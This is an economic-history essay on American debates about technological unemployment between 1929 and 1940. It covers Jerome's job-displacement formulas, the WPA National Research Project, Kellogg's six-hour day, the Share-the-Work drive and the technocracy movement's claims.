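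It also thought this could continue, because Americans had shown an "almost insatiable appetite for goods and services". Shorter working hours would also help, since people with free time buy cars, books and cinema tickets. One contributor to the congressional volume went further and wrote that there was "never any danger of production outrunning consumption".

The committee accepted that technological unemployment existed. It asked for continuing attention to the problem and acknowledged that skilled workers might have to learn new trades and lose time between jobs. But it treated these as temporary side effects of a gain that was "real and permanent".

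The claim about services has held up well. Young women in the 1930s found work in restaurants, offices and beauty parlours when telephone exchanges stopped hiring them. The weakness was the assumption that buyers would always have the money. The purchasing power of wages was growing by 2.1 per cent a year, while the economist F. C. Mills estimated that output per factory worker grew by 3.8 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. The two figures cover different years and different groups of workers, so the comparison is rough. But if pay grows more slowly than output, either people other than wage earners have to buy the difference or firms have to invest it.

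*Recent Economic Changes*, the survey behind the committee's report, warned in its chapter on labour that rising productivity could sometimes create a surplus of workers even if the population stood still. The committee noticed that people were borrowing heavily to buy shares and that this had raised interest rates, but decided that the consequences "can not be measured at this time".

### How to count the jobs a machine saves

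The NBER was also sponsoring a study that had begun with the opposite worry, a shortage of labour. Jerome (1934) explained in *Summary*, the opening chapter of his book on mechanisation, that the work dated from 1923, when new limits on immigration had led some employers to ask who would dig the ditches and mine the coal. The NBER wanted to know whether machines could do the work of the missing immigrants. By the end of the decade people were asking whether machines were replacing too many workers, so Jerome, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, changed the question.

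Public discussion focused on dramatic examples. In one that Econlib reprints from Bix, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that a ditch-digging machine with an operator and an assistant could do the work of 44 labourers. Jerome (1934) gave a broader picture in a later chapter, *The Effects of Mechanization*, using 356 labour-saving changes collected through site visits and postal inquiries. Nearly two-thirds of these changes reduced the crew by fewer than ten men. Jerome concluded that a substantial part of labour saving came from a gradual "nibbling away" at the number of workers.

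The 356 changes cut the crews by 5,572 men in total. But many of the smaller crews were also producing more, so Jerome estimated how many men the old method would have needed for the new output, which raised the figure to about 8,633. He called this *constructive displacement*. It includes jobs that had never existed. By this measure, 14 changes account for about half of the men saved. That concentration is partly due to the survey, since the postal inquiry asked each firm for its single largest saving.

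For a whole industry Jerome set out several formulas. Two of them are

T = P₁ × (L₁ − L₀)

T = P₀ × (L₁ − L₀)

where P is output, L is the labour needed for each unit, 0 marks the starting year and 1 the later year. T is the change in employment that the change in productivity would have caused by itself. The formulas differ only in whether they apply the labour saving to the later output or to the earlier output.

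That choice matters a great deal when an industry is growing. In the car industry, for example, output per worker rose by 134 per cent and production by 212 per cent between 1923 and 1939. Suppose that 100 workers made 100 cars at the start, so L₀ is 1. By the end, each car takes 1 / 2.34, or 0.427, of a worker, and the industry makes 312 cars.

- By the first formula, T = 312 × (0.427 − 1), or about −179. Making the 1939 output with 1923 methods would have taken 312 workers, and the industry had only about 133.
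- By the second, T = 100 × (0.427 − 1), or about −57. Making the 1923 output with 1939 methods would have taken only 43 workers.

So from the same data, a union could claim that better methods had eliminated 179 jobs for every 100 that existed in 1923, and an employer could claim 57, even though employment in the industry rose. The larger number also relies on the unlikely assumption that people would have bought 312 cars at the prices required by 1923 methods. Jerome labelled his estimates as constructive rather than actual, but a speech or newspaper could easily leave out that distinction.

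### The National Research Project

In December 1935 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal agency that gave unemployed people paid public work, set up a project to study how new industrial techniques affected jobs. The project's director was David Weintraub, an economist who had already estimated that output per hour in American factories rose by 48 per cent between 1920 and 1929.

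The National Research Project was far larger than any earlier inquiry. In *The Research Program of the National Research Project*, Kaplan (1937), the Project's associate director, told a meeting of government statisticians that investigators had surveyed more than 700 factories and collected the job histories of over 20,000 workers. They also had personnel records for some 400,000 employees of thirteen railways, including the date and reason for each break in service. The Project took over and extended the NBER's surveys of the brick, cement, lumber, flour and beet-sugar industries, and followed up hand cigar makers after they were laid off.

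The National Research Project also compiled long statistical series. *Production, employment and productivity in 59 manufacturing industries, 1919-1936* (Magdoff, Siegel and Davis, 1939) brings together the three quantities needed for calculations like Jerome's. The Online Books Page's *More about National Research Project on Reemployment Opportunities* lists further volumes on coal, copper and iron mining, farming, lumber, garment making and the closure of the Amoskeag textile mills.

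Despite all this data, Kaplan declined to say how many people were technologically unemployed, because he didn't think the question had an answer. He gave the example of a mine that installs a coal-loading machine and dismisses some of the men who had loaded by hand. Even these men may not be clear cases, because the mine might otherwise have shut when a rival mine or another fuel was cheaper, and then the machine saved the jobs of everyone who stayed. Or the mine may already have shut, and the machine allowed it to reopen with a different crew, in which case nobody can point to the men the machine displaced.

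Kaplan next imagined nine workers who everyone agrees have lost their jobs to a machine. The plant keeps two of them, but lays off another worker to make room for one of the two. One finds work with a new firm and one with an old firm. One opens a grocery store, one peddles shoelaces, one falls ill, one goes on holiday and one looks for work. Only the one looking for work is plainly technologically unemployed. The worker laid off to make room may never have been near the machine.

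This is a good argument against labelling individuals, but the effect of a machine can still be measured. Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect of dial telephones without deciding which women were technologically unemployed. The Project could have attempted something similar with its local studies. It gave up the single national number that politicians and newspapers wanted.

Instead of using the label, Kaplan compared three things: the fall in labour needed per unit of output, the growth of output, and the growth in the number of people wanting work. Unemployment rises when output grows too slowly to make up for the other two. In *Unemployment and increasing productivity* (Weintraub and Posner, 1937), a paper for a government report on inventions, Weintraub applied this reasoning to the recovery. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper feature on that report, one of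 its conclusions was that even with no change in techniques, output would have to be higher than in 1929 to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level, because there were more people to employ.

Lebergott's later figures allow a check. If we set both the labour force and output of 1929 at 100, then 96.8 people had jobs that year. By 1937 the labour force had grown to about 110 and output was back to roughly 100, but unemployment was 14.3 per cent, so only about 94.3 people had jobs. Returning to the 1929 unemployment rate would have required 110 × 0.968 = 106.5 jobs. At 1937 output per worker, that meant producing 106.5 / 94.3, or about 1.13 times as much as in 1929.

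If output per worker had not changed since 1929, the figure would have been 1.10. On this count, ten of the thirteen points come from growth in the labour force and about three from higher productivity. But this understates the effect of better techniques because it counts workers rather than hours, and the working week was shorter in 1937 than in 1929. If it was a tenth shorter, about 85 people (94.3 × 0.9) working 1929 hours could have done the work of 1937, and output would have had to reach about 1.25 times its 1929 level to employ everyone at those hours. Shorter hours had kept down the number of people out of work. Fledderus and Van Kleeck report that production revived faster than employment between 1933 and 1937, and that more people began to talk of technological unemployment.

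The local studies were a useful corrective, because many of the worst cases of unemployment had little to do with machines. One study covered Brazil, a small town in Indiana whose main employers made clay products. WPA (1940) reported that these plants employed an average of 1,565 workers in 1929, 162 in 1933 and 282 in 1935. In 1936, a year of recovery, more than a third of the town's employable people were out of work. The town had been losing jobs long before the slump, which eliminated most of those that remained. Its unemployed needed the same help whatever had caused their job losses.

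### Ogburn's list of inventions

Weintraub and Posner wrote their paper for *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a government report published in July 1937. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the report for the National Resources Committee, a New Deal planning body. He had already led a large study of social trends for Hoover, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013). According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the 1937 report was 450,000 words long and Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise.

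Ogburn wanted to work out the social effects of inventions early enough for governments to prepare. He argued that if officials at the start of the century had foreseen the car, they would have built wider roads and planned the suburbs better. He thought there would usually be time. For nineteen important inventions, his researchers found an average of 24 years between the first patent or working model and practical use, another 14 years to commercial success, and 12 more until the invention was important. If the whole process takes fifty years, a government can prepare by watching existing inventions instead of guessing future ones.

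The report named thirteen inventions that deserved immediate study. Some became as important as Ogburn expected:

| Invention on the 1937 list | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Picked nearly all American cotton by about 1970 |
| Air conditioning | Became normal in homes, offices and factories, above all in the South |
| Television | Reached most American homes by the mid-1950s |
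| Plastics | Grew into a major industry |
| Synthetic rubber | Became essential during the Second World War |
| Photoelectric cell | Became common in automatic doors and in counting and sorting equipment |
| Cotton- and wool-like fibres from cellulose | Grew, but fibres made from oil overtook them |
| Facsimile transmission | Spread through offices in the 1980s, but never delivered newspapers to homes on any scale |
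| Automobile trailer | Gave rise to mobile homes, without changing how most people live |
| Prefabricated houses | Remained a minority of new housing |
| Steep-flight aircraft | Found specialised uses, mainly as helicopters |
| Petrol from coal | Germany relied on it during the war, but it cost too much to catch on in the United States |
| Tray agriculture (growing plants in nutrient solution) | Remained a small part of farming |

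About half of Ogburn's list did well, which is better than the general record of such forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects, which Ogburn most wanted to foresee, were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. His list also left out nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet engines and the electronic computer.

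Ogburn's most striking forecast about jobs was that the mechanical cotton picker might send a flood of surplus labour from the South to northern and western cities. The report warned that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic and that southern politics might change. Millions of Black southerners did move to those cities over the next three decades, and southern politics did change. But many left for war work before the pickers arrived in numbers, and a shortage of farm workers could itself lead planters to buy machines, as in the Mississippi flood counties. Ogburn was right about the direction of events but probably overstated the machine's role. The federal government made no serious preparations for the changes he forecast.

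The report's main proposal was a permanent national board to follow new inventions and coordinate the existing planning bodies in 47 states and over a thousand cities. Roosevelt turned the National Resources Committee into a planning board in 1939, but Congress, which had come to dislike federal planning, abolished it in 1943. Congress had no standing office for studying the effects of new technology until it created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972.

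### Roosevelt, the monopoly committee and a tax on machines

In his *Annual Message to the Congress* of 3 January 1940, Roosevelt (1940) admitted that production was back to its 1929 level while millions remained unemployed. He said the country had "not yet found a way to employ the surplus of our labor" that efficient industry had created. He argued that facing the task of "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away" was not defeatism.

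The president's diagnosis owed something to the technological unemployment debate, but his remedy did not. He proposed no limit on invention and called an increase in national income the only sure way to take up the slack. In Weintraub and Kaplan's terms, he accepted the fall in labour per unit and wanted output to grow faster than labour per unit fell. People who quote that phrase as a sign of alarm about machines often miss this.

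Three months later the Temporary National Economic Committee took up the subject. Congress had created it in 1938 to investigate monopoly, and its members came from both houses and several executive departments. They included Lubin, who by then ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Roll Call's *Photo from the Attic* (2011) dates the first public hearings to 1 December 1938. The technology hearings ran from 8 to 26 April 1940, and U.S. Congress' *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940) records them under the title "Technology and concentration of economic power".

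The Temporary National Economic Committee, which investigated monopoly, had reason to study machines because compensating displaced workers through lower prices depends on competition. Lewis Lorwin and John Blair wrote its monograph on the subject, *Technology in Our Economy*. By 1941 the committee had produced so many hearings and monographs that it printed a separate guide to them (Temporary National Economic Committee, 1941).

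Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, the chairman, also proposed a tax. His 1940 plan would have taxed employers who spent little on labour relative to their output and given credits to those who spent more. If two firms each produced $1 million of goods, one with a wage bill of $200,000 and the other with $400,000, the first would pay and the second would gain, so replacing workers with machines would become less profitable. But the tax took no account of why a firm's wage bill was small. An oil refinery that had never needed many workers would pay as much as a mill that had just dismissed half of its own. Congress did not pass the proposal.

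### Why the inquiries stopped

Rearmament soon gave work to the unemployed whom Roosevelt had described in January 1940. In the same message he had rejected the "European solution" of employing them to build excessive armaments, while noting that defence was the only important increase in his budget. Rearmament grew far beyond what he had requested. The WPA moved its workers to work on airports, barracks and military roads (WPA 1943), and closed because so few people still needed it. The monopoly committee lost its funding in 1941. That December, Fabricant (1941), in *The Relation Between Factory Employment and Output Since 1899*, contrasted the new demand for factory workers with the 1920s and 1930s, when factories had openings only to replace people who left.

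Full employment left the inquiries' questions about individual workers unanswered, but it removed the government's reason to fund studies of what happened to those displaced by new methods. Employers were now short of labour, and a method that let one person do the work of three helped the war effort.

The most lasting result was a monthly survey of unemployment in general, which the WPA's research staff began in 1940. They interviewed a sample of households and asked who was working and who was looking for work. The Census Bureau took over the survey in 1942, and the American unemployment rate still comes from it. Eleven years after a British minister told Parliament that the United States compiled no official unemployment statistics, the country had a reliable monthly figure.

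Lubin had asked what happens to people after they lose their jobs, but the federal government did not start a regular national survey of displaced workers until 1984.

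## Voluntary work-sharing: Kellogg's six-hour day and the Share-the-Work drive

While federal inquiries tried to count the unemployed, some employers cut working hours to keep workers or hire more. Fred Best (1981), in *The History and Current Relevance of Work Sharing*, distinguishes two reasons. A firm may shorten everyone's week to avoid dismissing workers when it loses customers, or to make room for people who are already out of work. Most American employers who cut hours in the early 1930s had lost customers, but Kellogg's, the cereal maker, kept its factory running day and night and hired more people.

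### Who pays for a shorter week

As in the earlier example, a factory that cuts the week from 48 hours to 40 can employ 120 people instead of 100. In general, if hours per worker fall by a fraction c and the factory still needs the same total hours of labour, the number of jobs rises by the fraction

c / (1 − c)

Cutting hours by a sixth therefore increases jobs by a fifth, a cut of a quarter increases them by a third, and a cut of a third increases them by half. To maintain weekly pay, the employer has to raise the hourly rate by the same fraction as jobs increase.

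Suppose the rate starts at 50 cents an hour. Each of the 100 workers earns $24 a week, and the wage bill is $2,400. After the cut, the new rate decides who pays for the extra 20 workers:

| New hourly rate | Weekly pay of each worker | Employer's weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $20 | $2,400 |
| 55 cents | $22 | $2,640 |
| 60 cents | $24 | $2,880 |

At 50 cents an hour, the original workers together give up $400 a week, which is what the newcomers earn. At 60 cents, the employer covers the newcomers' wages instead.

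Supporters of shorter hours hoped to avoid this choice, because people may work faster in a shorter day. If output per hour rose by a fifth, the employer could protect weekly pay by paying 60 cents an hour, and each unit would cost no more to make. But the factory would then need only 4,000 hours of work, which 100 people can supply in 40 hours each, so it would hire nobody unless it sold more.

### Kellogg's four shifts

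On 1 December 1930 Kellogg's replaced the three eight-hour shifts at its main factory in Battle Creek, Michigan, with four six-hour shifts. The company had about 2,500 employees, according to Time's *Medicine*. Production ran six days a week, so a worker's week fell from 48 hours to 36.

Lewis Brown, the company's president, said in a statement published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) that Kellogg's had made the change to relieve unemployment in the town, but he expected the problem to outlast the slump. During the boom, engineers had developed automatic machines that firms had not yet installed when business collapsed, so a recovery might still leave more people than jobs. He didn't want to hold the machines back, because foreign competitors were buying them too.

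Kellogg's raised base rates by 12.5 per cent, but keeping weekly pay the same would have taken a 33.3 per cent rise, so a worker on the base rate earned about 16 per cent less. The lowest-paid men lost nothing, because the company guaranteed them $4 a day, which was what they had earned in eight hours. Night workers lost the most, about 23 per cent before bonuses, because the company also stopped paying them 10 per cent extra. Brown argued that lower prices had left people on the new rates about as well off as in 1928, but consumer prices did not fall that far until about the start of 1932.

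Replacing three crews with four should have required a third more people, but the company reported an increase of about 20 per cent. With a fifth more people each working three-quarters of the hours, total hours worked fell to 90 per cent of the earlier level. Brown said that daily output had risen, so output per hour must have gone up by at least 11 per cent. For every $100 the original workers had earned before the change, they now earned about $84 and the newcomers about $17. Almost all of the newcomers' wages therefore came out of the original workers' pay, while faster work paid for the higher hourly rate. This pay estimate is rough because it leaves out bonuses and the special rates.

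Brown compared the new system to a relay race, in which four runners who each sprint a quarter of a mile beat one man who runs the whole mile. The factory had also abolished the meal break, so work no longer slowed down before it or took time to pick up afterwards. Overheads were two and a half times the cost of direct labour, so making more cereal in the same building saved the company more than any saving on wages. These are the employer's own claims, but women in the factory supported one of them, telling government investigators that machines used to run short-handed during the lunch break and that spoiled work and breakdowns had since become less common.

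### What the women thought of it

The investigators, from the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor, interviewed 434 women. Ethel Best (1933) reported the results in *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* without naming the factory, which Hunnicutt (1992), in *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day*, identifies as Kellogg's. By the time of the interviews, the company had raised women's rates again, to 25 per cent above the old level. Even so, pay records for 196 women show that 77 per cent earned less a week in April 1932 than in September 1930, usually by less than 20 per cent. Prices fell by roughly 15 per cent over those months, so more than half of the women could buy more than before.

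Of the 405 women who gave an opinion, 85 per cent liked the six-hour day. Married women mostly valued the time for their homes and children. Single women more often mentioned recreation, and one was learning to fly. Only 46 women did not prefer six hours, and nearly all gave lower pay as the reason. Widowed, separated and divorced women were about twice as likely as the others to object, perhaps because more of them supported a home alone. The hours also caused some trouble. One woman said there was "not much you can do with leisure time" after midnight, and more than half felt they needed food during a shift with no meal break, so the company began selling milk.

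The investigators interviewed only women who still had jobs, at a time when nearly a quarter of the labour force had none. Some of the women said that everyone was taking pay cuts and that they at least got time off in return. Nearly two-fifths of those interviewed had joined after the change to six hours and may have owed their jobs to it. But among those who had worked both schedules in the factory, 77 per cent preferred six hours.

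### The return to eight hours

A vote in 1946 is better evidence of what the workers wanted, because unemployment was low and they knew they could earn more. The factory had gone back to eight-hour shifts during the war. Union records that Hunnicutt found show 1,477 votes against eight hours and 440 in favour, with about 87 per cent of the women and 71 per cent of the men against.

Management then won the right for individual departments to vote on their own hours. Workers with long service usually called these votes because they wanted more hours and pay, and women and newer workers opposed them. One department after another switched to eight hours, until the six-hour departments consisted mainly of women, older men and disabled workers. In 1984 the company threatened to move jobs to other cities unless these departments accepted eight hours. They did so in December, ending a six-hour day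 that had survived in part of the factory for 54 years.

Hunnicutt attributes the change mainly to a shift in ideas. Kellogg's managers had once believed that industrial progress would free people from work, but they came to believe that it meant more work for more people. Costs probably mattered as well. Pensions and insurance cost an employer the same per worker regardless of hours, so benefits of $12 a week would add 25 cents an hour for someone who works 48 hours and 33 cents for someone who works 36. Fred Best describes the growth of such benefits as a barrier to shorter hours throughout American industry.

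The union also limited how far its members would share work. Its 1941 contract required the company to lay off workers with less than five years' service before cutting the others' week below 30 hours.

### The Share-the-Work drive

Within a month of the 1929 crash, President Hoover asked leading industrialists to spread the available work by temporarily shortening the working week, and to hold hourly wages steady. *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, 2013) describes how a committee he created in October 1930 promoted the idea through pamphlets and radio talks. The committee's prime example was US Steel, which was running at 38 per cent of capacity that December but had as many employees as a year earlier. The company had cut the average week from 46.2 hours to 34.4, which at unchanged hourly rates reduced average weekly pay by about a quarter.

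In August 1932 Hoover called a conference of business committees from the twelve Federal Reserve districts. Walter Teagle, the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, took charge of a national campaign with the slogan "Job Security by Job Sharing". Hoover said in *The President's News Conference* (1932) that the organisers had talked to the unions but would bring them fully into the work only after securing employers' interest.

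The campaign let each employer choose a method. *The Share-the-Work National Plan*, a trade-magazine article from October 1932, summarises reports from about 5,000 companies. Of these, 3,857 had cut the number of working days, 2,336 had shortened the day, 1,338 alternated shifts or individuals, 1,170 rotated days off and 380 had introduced shorter shifts. Some combined several methods. A manufacturer of parts for wooden boxes went from 55 hours a week to 48, then 40, then 32. A hotel company kept over 1,400 people in work, partly by requiring all its staff to take three days off a month. The California walnut growers gave women two weeks' work followed by a week off and counted this as a third more jobs, although the formula above gives half more.

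Most of these firms made the change to avoid dismissals, and few meant it to last. In an interview in the Poverty Bay Herald's *Five-Day Week* (1932), Teagle called the campaign an emergency measure and said longer hours might return with prosperity. A survey of 44,025 establishments by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) found that only 5.4 per cent had adopted the five-day week permanently for any of their staff.

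Teagle hoped to find jobs for one to two million people, and said that his own company employed 38,000 instead of 30,000 because of the five-day week. By February 1933 his committee estimated that work-spreading had helped five million. A Commerce Department survey suggested that 80 per cent of employers shared work in some way, and that a quarter of workers had their jobs because of it. These job estimates hold only if employers would otherwise have kept the old hours and dismissed people. Employers had also shortened the week in earlier slumps without any campaign.

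### Who carried the cost

Teagle admitted that employers could not cut hours without cutting pay. He defended this by comparing the slump to a famine, arguing that nobody would feed two-thirds of the hungry and let the rest starve, and that there was now "a partial famine in work". The country had no national unemployment insurance, so three days' pay was far better than none for someone who would otherwise have been dismissed. Employers also said they could not pay for labour their customers no longer needed. When the New York congressman Fiorello La Guardia asked at a hearing whether shorter hours meant lower wages, a manufacturers' spokesman named Emery replied that "men are not paid for work they do not do", in testimony printed in *Unemployment in the United States*.

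Union leaders endorsed shorter hours but wanted weekly pay held steady, partly for reasons of fairness. One critic, quoted by Fred Best, complained that "industry is asking labor to bear the major costs of unemployment relief". At a fixed hourly rate, workers who still had jobs supported those who would have lost them, while shareholders and taxpayers contributed nothing. The other argument was about aggregate demand. At the same hourly rate, 120 people working 40 hours a week have no more to spend in total than 100 people working 48, so sharing work could not bring customers back. Paying all 120 their old weekly wage would have given workers more to spend, but it would also have raised costs for firms that were already losing money.

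Time (1931) pointed out that supporters of the five-day week in 1928 and 1929 had meant to cut hours without cutting wages. By 1932 many employers were cutting hourly rates as well as hours, despite Hoover's request. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1932) reported that average earnings in sawmills fell from 35.9 cents an hour in 1930 to 25.6 cents in 1932, while actual weekly hours fell from 48.6 to 40.1. Weekly earnings fell by 41 per cent, from $17.46 to $10.25, whereas the shorter week alone would have cut them by about 17 per cent. The labour historian Philip Foner, whom Hunnicutt cites, dismissed employers' work-sharing as a dodge to cut wages. That fits the sawmills much better than Kellogg's, which raised its hourly rates.

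### Ninety years of hours data

Neumann and colleagues examined whether the campaigns changed what employers did. Total hours in an industry are the number of workers multiplied by the average week, so an employer who needs less labour can cut either. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and the share of a fall that comes from shorter weeks is

(change in the log of weekly hours) / (change in the log of total hours)

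Between June 1930 and June 1932, for example, the average week in American manufacturing fell from 44.5 hours to 32.8 and the number of workers fell from 7.56 million to 5.10 million. Total hours halved, and shorter weeks account for 44 per cent of the fall under the formula.

Neumann and colleagues calculated this share over successive three-month periods for eleven manufacturing industries. The table gives the median for periods when total hours were falling:

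| Period | Share of the fall due to shorter weeks |
|---|---|
| 1920 to October 1929 | 36% |
| November 1929 to October 1930 | 43% |
| November 1930 to August 1932 (Hoover's committees) | 52% |
| September 1932 to July 1933 (Share-the-Work drive) | 71% |
| August to December 1933 (President's Reemployment Agreement) | 89% |
| January 1934 to May 1935 | 43% |

For manufacturing as a whole, the share was only 15 per cent in the 2000s, when employers relied mainly on layoffs. The published version, *Comparisons of Weekly Hours over the Past Century* (2013), puts the share at 50 to 90 per cent in the work-sharing periods and concludes that the policies appear to be responsible.

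The timing supports that conclusion, since the share rose with each new campaign and fell back when other rules replaced Roosevelt's 1933 agreement. Unemployment insurance and union preferences can't fully explain why layoffs became more common after the Second World War. The insurance paid people who had lost their jobs but not those on short time, and unions may have preferred to let junior workers go. But employers relied on shorter weeks about as little in the 1920s, when unions were weak and there was no unemployment insurance, as they did in the 1950s.

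The share does not measure how many jobs the campaigns saved. If factories had kept to 44.5 hours, the work available in June 1932 would have employed about 3.8 million people instead of 5.1 million, so shorter weeks preserved about 1.3 million factory jobs. But if shorter weeks had made up 36 per cent of the fall, as in the 1920s, about 4.8 million people would still have been employed. By that estimate, Hoover's early campaigns saved roughly 270,000 jobs, and employers would have preserved the rest without being asked. Even 270,000 may be too high, because the slump was far deeper than those of the 1920s and firms may have cut hours more for that reason alone. Neumann and colleagues report that, in preliminary work, the effects persist after allowing for the business cycle, the season, and monetary and relief policy. But they have no group of similar employers whom Hoover left alone, so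 they can't separate his influence from the firms' own wish to keep trained workers.

Shorter weeks could also delay hiring. In the few cases between November 1930 and August 1932 when an industry's total hours rose, 80 per cent of the rise came from lengthening the week, as employers mostly gave existing workers more hours before hiring anyone new. *The Share-the-Work Movement*, a newspaper editorial, lists preventing this among the campaign's aims, and during Teagle's drive the share from longer weeks fell to 49 per cent.

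## The technocracy movement

In 1932, while Walter Teagle was presenting job-sharing as an emergency measure that might end with the slump, a group of engineers and architects in New York told reporters that the shortage of work was permanent. They thought wages could no longer support people, because machines would keep reducing the hours that employers had to pay for. They called their programme *technocracy*, or government by technical experts. They wanted engineers to run the North American economy, and later proposed replacing money with certificates for units of energy.

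### From Veblen to Columbia University

Much of the idea came from Thorstein Veblen, an American economist who wrote magazine essays on engineers and business in 1919 and republished them in 1921 as *The Engineers and the Price System*. Veblen argued that the owners of industry often held output down to increase profit, while engineers knew how to produce as much as possible. In the last chapter he sketched a "soviet of technicians", a small council that would allocate power, materials and transport among the main industries. Economists would advise the council, which would keep businessmen out of every responsible post.

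Veblen did not expect this to happen soon. He said he wrote the chapter to show that there need be "no fear, and no hope" of a revolution in America. Engineers were loyal to their employers, and the public regarded them as "a somewhat fantastic brotherhood of over-specialized cranks". Anyone who wanted to change this would have to survey the country's industry, show how much it wasted, and plan who would run what. The technocrats later attempted all three.

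Their leader was Howard Scott, a fast-talking resident of Greenwich Village who called himself an engineer. In 1919 he helped form the Technical Alliance, whose members included Veblen, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz and the economics writer Stuart Chase. *Technocracy* (Temple, 1944), a hostile socialist account, also lists Wesley Mitchell, the economist who directed research at the NBER. The Alliance began a survey of energy use in industry but broke up in 1921 without finishing it.

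About nine years later Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave Scott a room there and told him to put his ideas on record. In 1932 they formed the Committee on Technocracy and resumed the work as the Energy Survey of North America. They planned a chart for each of 3,000 commodities, showing the energy, workers and hours that went into it and the amount produced since 1830. According to Time's *Technocrats*, an architects' relief committee had set aside $100,000 for the work, and two dozen otherwise unemployed architects were compiling the data.

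### Why wages were supposed to fail

The technocrats expected output per hour to grow without limit. Scott wrote that the labour needed for each unit was "approaching the limit of zero" in the best plants. The technocrats argued that total output would level off because people can eat, wear and use only so much, and that each new machine would then reduce the hours of work. Since most people live on wages, they would have less to spend just as factories could make more. According to a reviewer's summary in the Virginia Quarterly Review, large firms could not stop production because they still had debts to pay. The firms would buy more machines to cut costs, and so dismiss more of the workers who bought their goods. Scott expected each depression to be worse than the last.

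This argument takes for granted that hourly pay, measured in what it can buy, will lag behind output per hour and that nobody else will spend the difference. The wage system fails only if both happen. Suppose, for illustration, that workers make one unit an hour for 70 cents, and their employers sell 100 units at $1 each. The workers earn $70 in total. If output per hour doubles and sales stay at 100 units, employers need only 50 hours of work. At 70 cents an hour, the workers earn $35, and their spending falls by half. But if hourly pay doubles too, they still earn $70 for half the work. If the price halves instead, their $35 buys as much as $70 did before.

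The technocrats had some evidence that pay was lagging, since the purchasing power of wages had grown more slowly than output per factory worker in the 1920s. They had much less evidence that consumption had a limit, and both Keynes and the Committee on Recent Economic Changes had given reasons to doubt it. In 1932 millions of people had stopped buying because they had no money, not because they had enough, and more spending could solve that problem without abolishing wages.

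### Bricks, flour and steel

The technocrats became famous less for this argument than for their startling figures, which newspapers around the world repeated. Time reported their claim that 100 men in fewer than a dozen plants could make all the bricks the country needed. *Machine-Ridden*, a New Zealand newspaper article archived on Papers Past, repeated an American magazine's statement that a modern plant made 400,000 bricks a day per man.

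The claim that one man could make 400,000 bricks a day apparently counts a machine's entire output as his work. Dankert mentions a brick-making machine in Chicago that could turn out 40,000 an hour, when a man working by hand had made 450 in eight hours. That machine would make 400,000 bricks in a ten-hour day. At about two kilograms each, they would weigh about 800 tonnes. The figure leaves out the other people who had to dig the clay, fire the kilns and load the bricks.

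John Van Deventer, the editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age*, checked other claims. Scott had said that a flour worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, but Van Deventer found that the figure was 500. Scott's number may originally have been the output of a whole mill, since the New Zealand article gives 30,000 for a mill in Minneapolis, though in bushels. Scott had also claimed that output per iron worker had risen 650-fold, but Van Deventer found a 23-fold increase over fifty years. Jones (2003), in the university lecture notes *Denouement*, observes that such errors were especially damaging to a movement that based its authority on technical competence.

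Some examples counted only the people at the machine. Temple describes a road-building machine that, according to Scott, laid eight miles of surface a day with two workers. But it also needed about 35 trucks to supply it and a large gang of labourers to build the feeder lanes. Hardcastle's *Technocracy* (1933), written for a British socialist monthly, identifies the same fault in the flour and iron figures, which left out the labour needed to build the plant and supply its fuel and transport.

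The technocrats' own steel figures contradicted their theory that labour was on its way to zero. They said that American mills used 600 million hours of labour to make 11 million tons of steel in 1900, and 770 million hours to make 58 million tons in 1929. Time printed this as a fall from 70 hours a ton to 13, but the first figure should be about 55. Labour per ton still fell by three-quarters, but total hours rose by 28 per cent because customers bought more than five times as much steel.

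For factories in general, Hardcastle cited the technocrats' figures for 1920 to 1929, when employment fell by 6 per cent and output rose by 36 per cent. Output per worker therefore rose by 45 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year, though Hardcastle mistakenly put the annual rate at nearly 7 per cent. The technocrats were right that productivity was rising fast, and they publicised it to people who would never have read Alford's tables. But the business economist Virgil Jordan, whose figures appear in Dominion's *Soundness Doubted* (1933), calculated that other occupations had taken on the 550,000 workers displaced from factories and 500,000 more.

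The technocrats expected about 25 million unemployed by 1934, but unemployment peaked in 1933 at about half that. They were much closer in predicting that if factories returned to their 1929 output, half of the 12 to 14 million people then out of work would still have no job. When output recovered in 1937, roughly 7.7 million people were still unemployed on Lebergott's count, though much of the reason was a larger labour force, which the technocrats' argument about machines did not cover.

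Outsiders could not check how the technocrats had arrived at most of their numbers, because the technocrats had published few of their charts. Time first reported that about 150 charts were complete. In December 1932, Time's *Technocrat* reported that charts of about 50 industries were ready for display, and that headquarters described 300 others as too significant to reveal. Over the same period, the reported output of a machine said to replace 10,000 men fell from 540 light bulbs a minute to 442, while the number of men it was said to replace stayed the same.

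### Energy certificates

At the height of the publicity, Scott said that "Technocracy proposes no solution", but the movement's 1934 textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*, proposed one in detail. It named no author for its lessons, though readers have credited much of it to M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist who later became famous for predicting a peak in American oil production.

The technocrats rejected money because people can save it, lend it, steal it and use it to buy power over others. Their alternative, which an online transcription of the course's twenty-first lesson, *The Design* (2010), sets out, would have worked like this:

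1. A governing board estimates how much energy the continent can afford to use over the next two years.
2. The board sets aside what it needs for new buildings, roads, local transport, schools, hospitals and the care of children.
3. It divides the rest equally among all adults, whether or not they are working, and issues each of them certificates.
4. To buy something, a person signs a certificate and hands it over. The certificate has no face value until the distribution staff punch it with the item's catalogue number, the quantity and the energy used to make it.
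5. A central office deducts that energy from the buyer's balance and counts the sale by product, region, occupation, age and sex.
6. When the two years end, any unspent allowance lapses and the board issues a new one.

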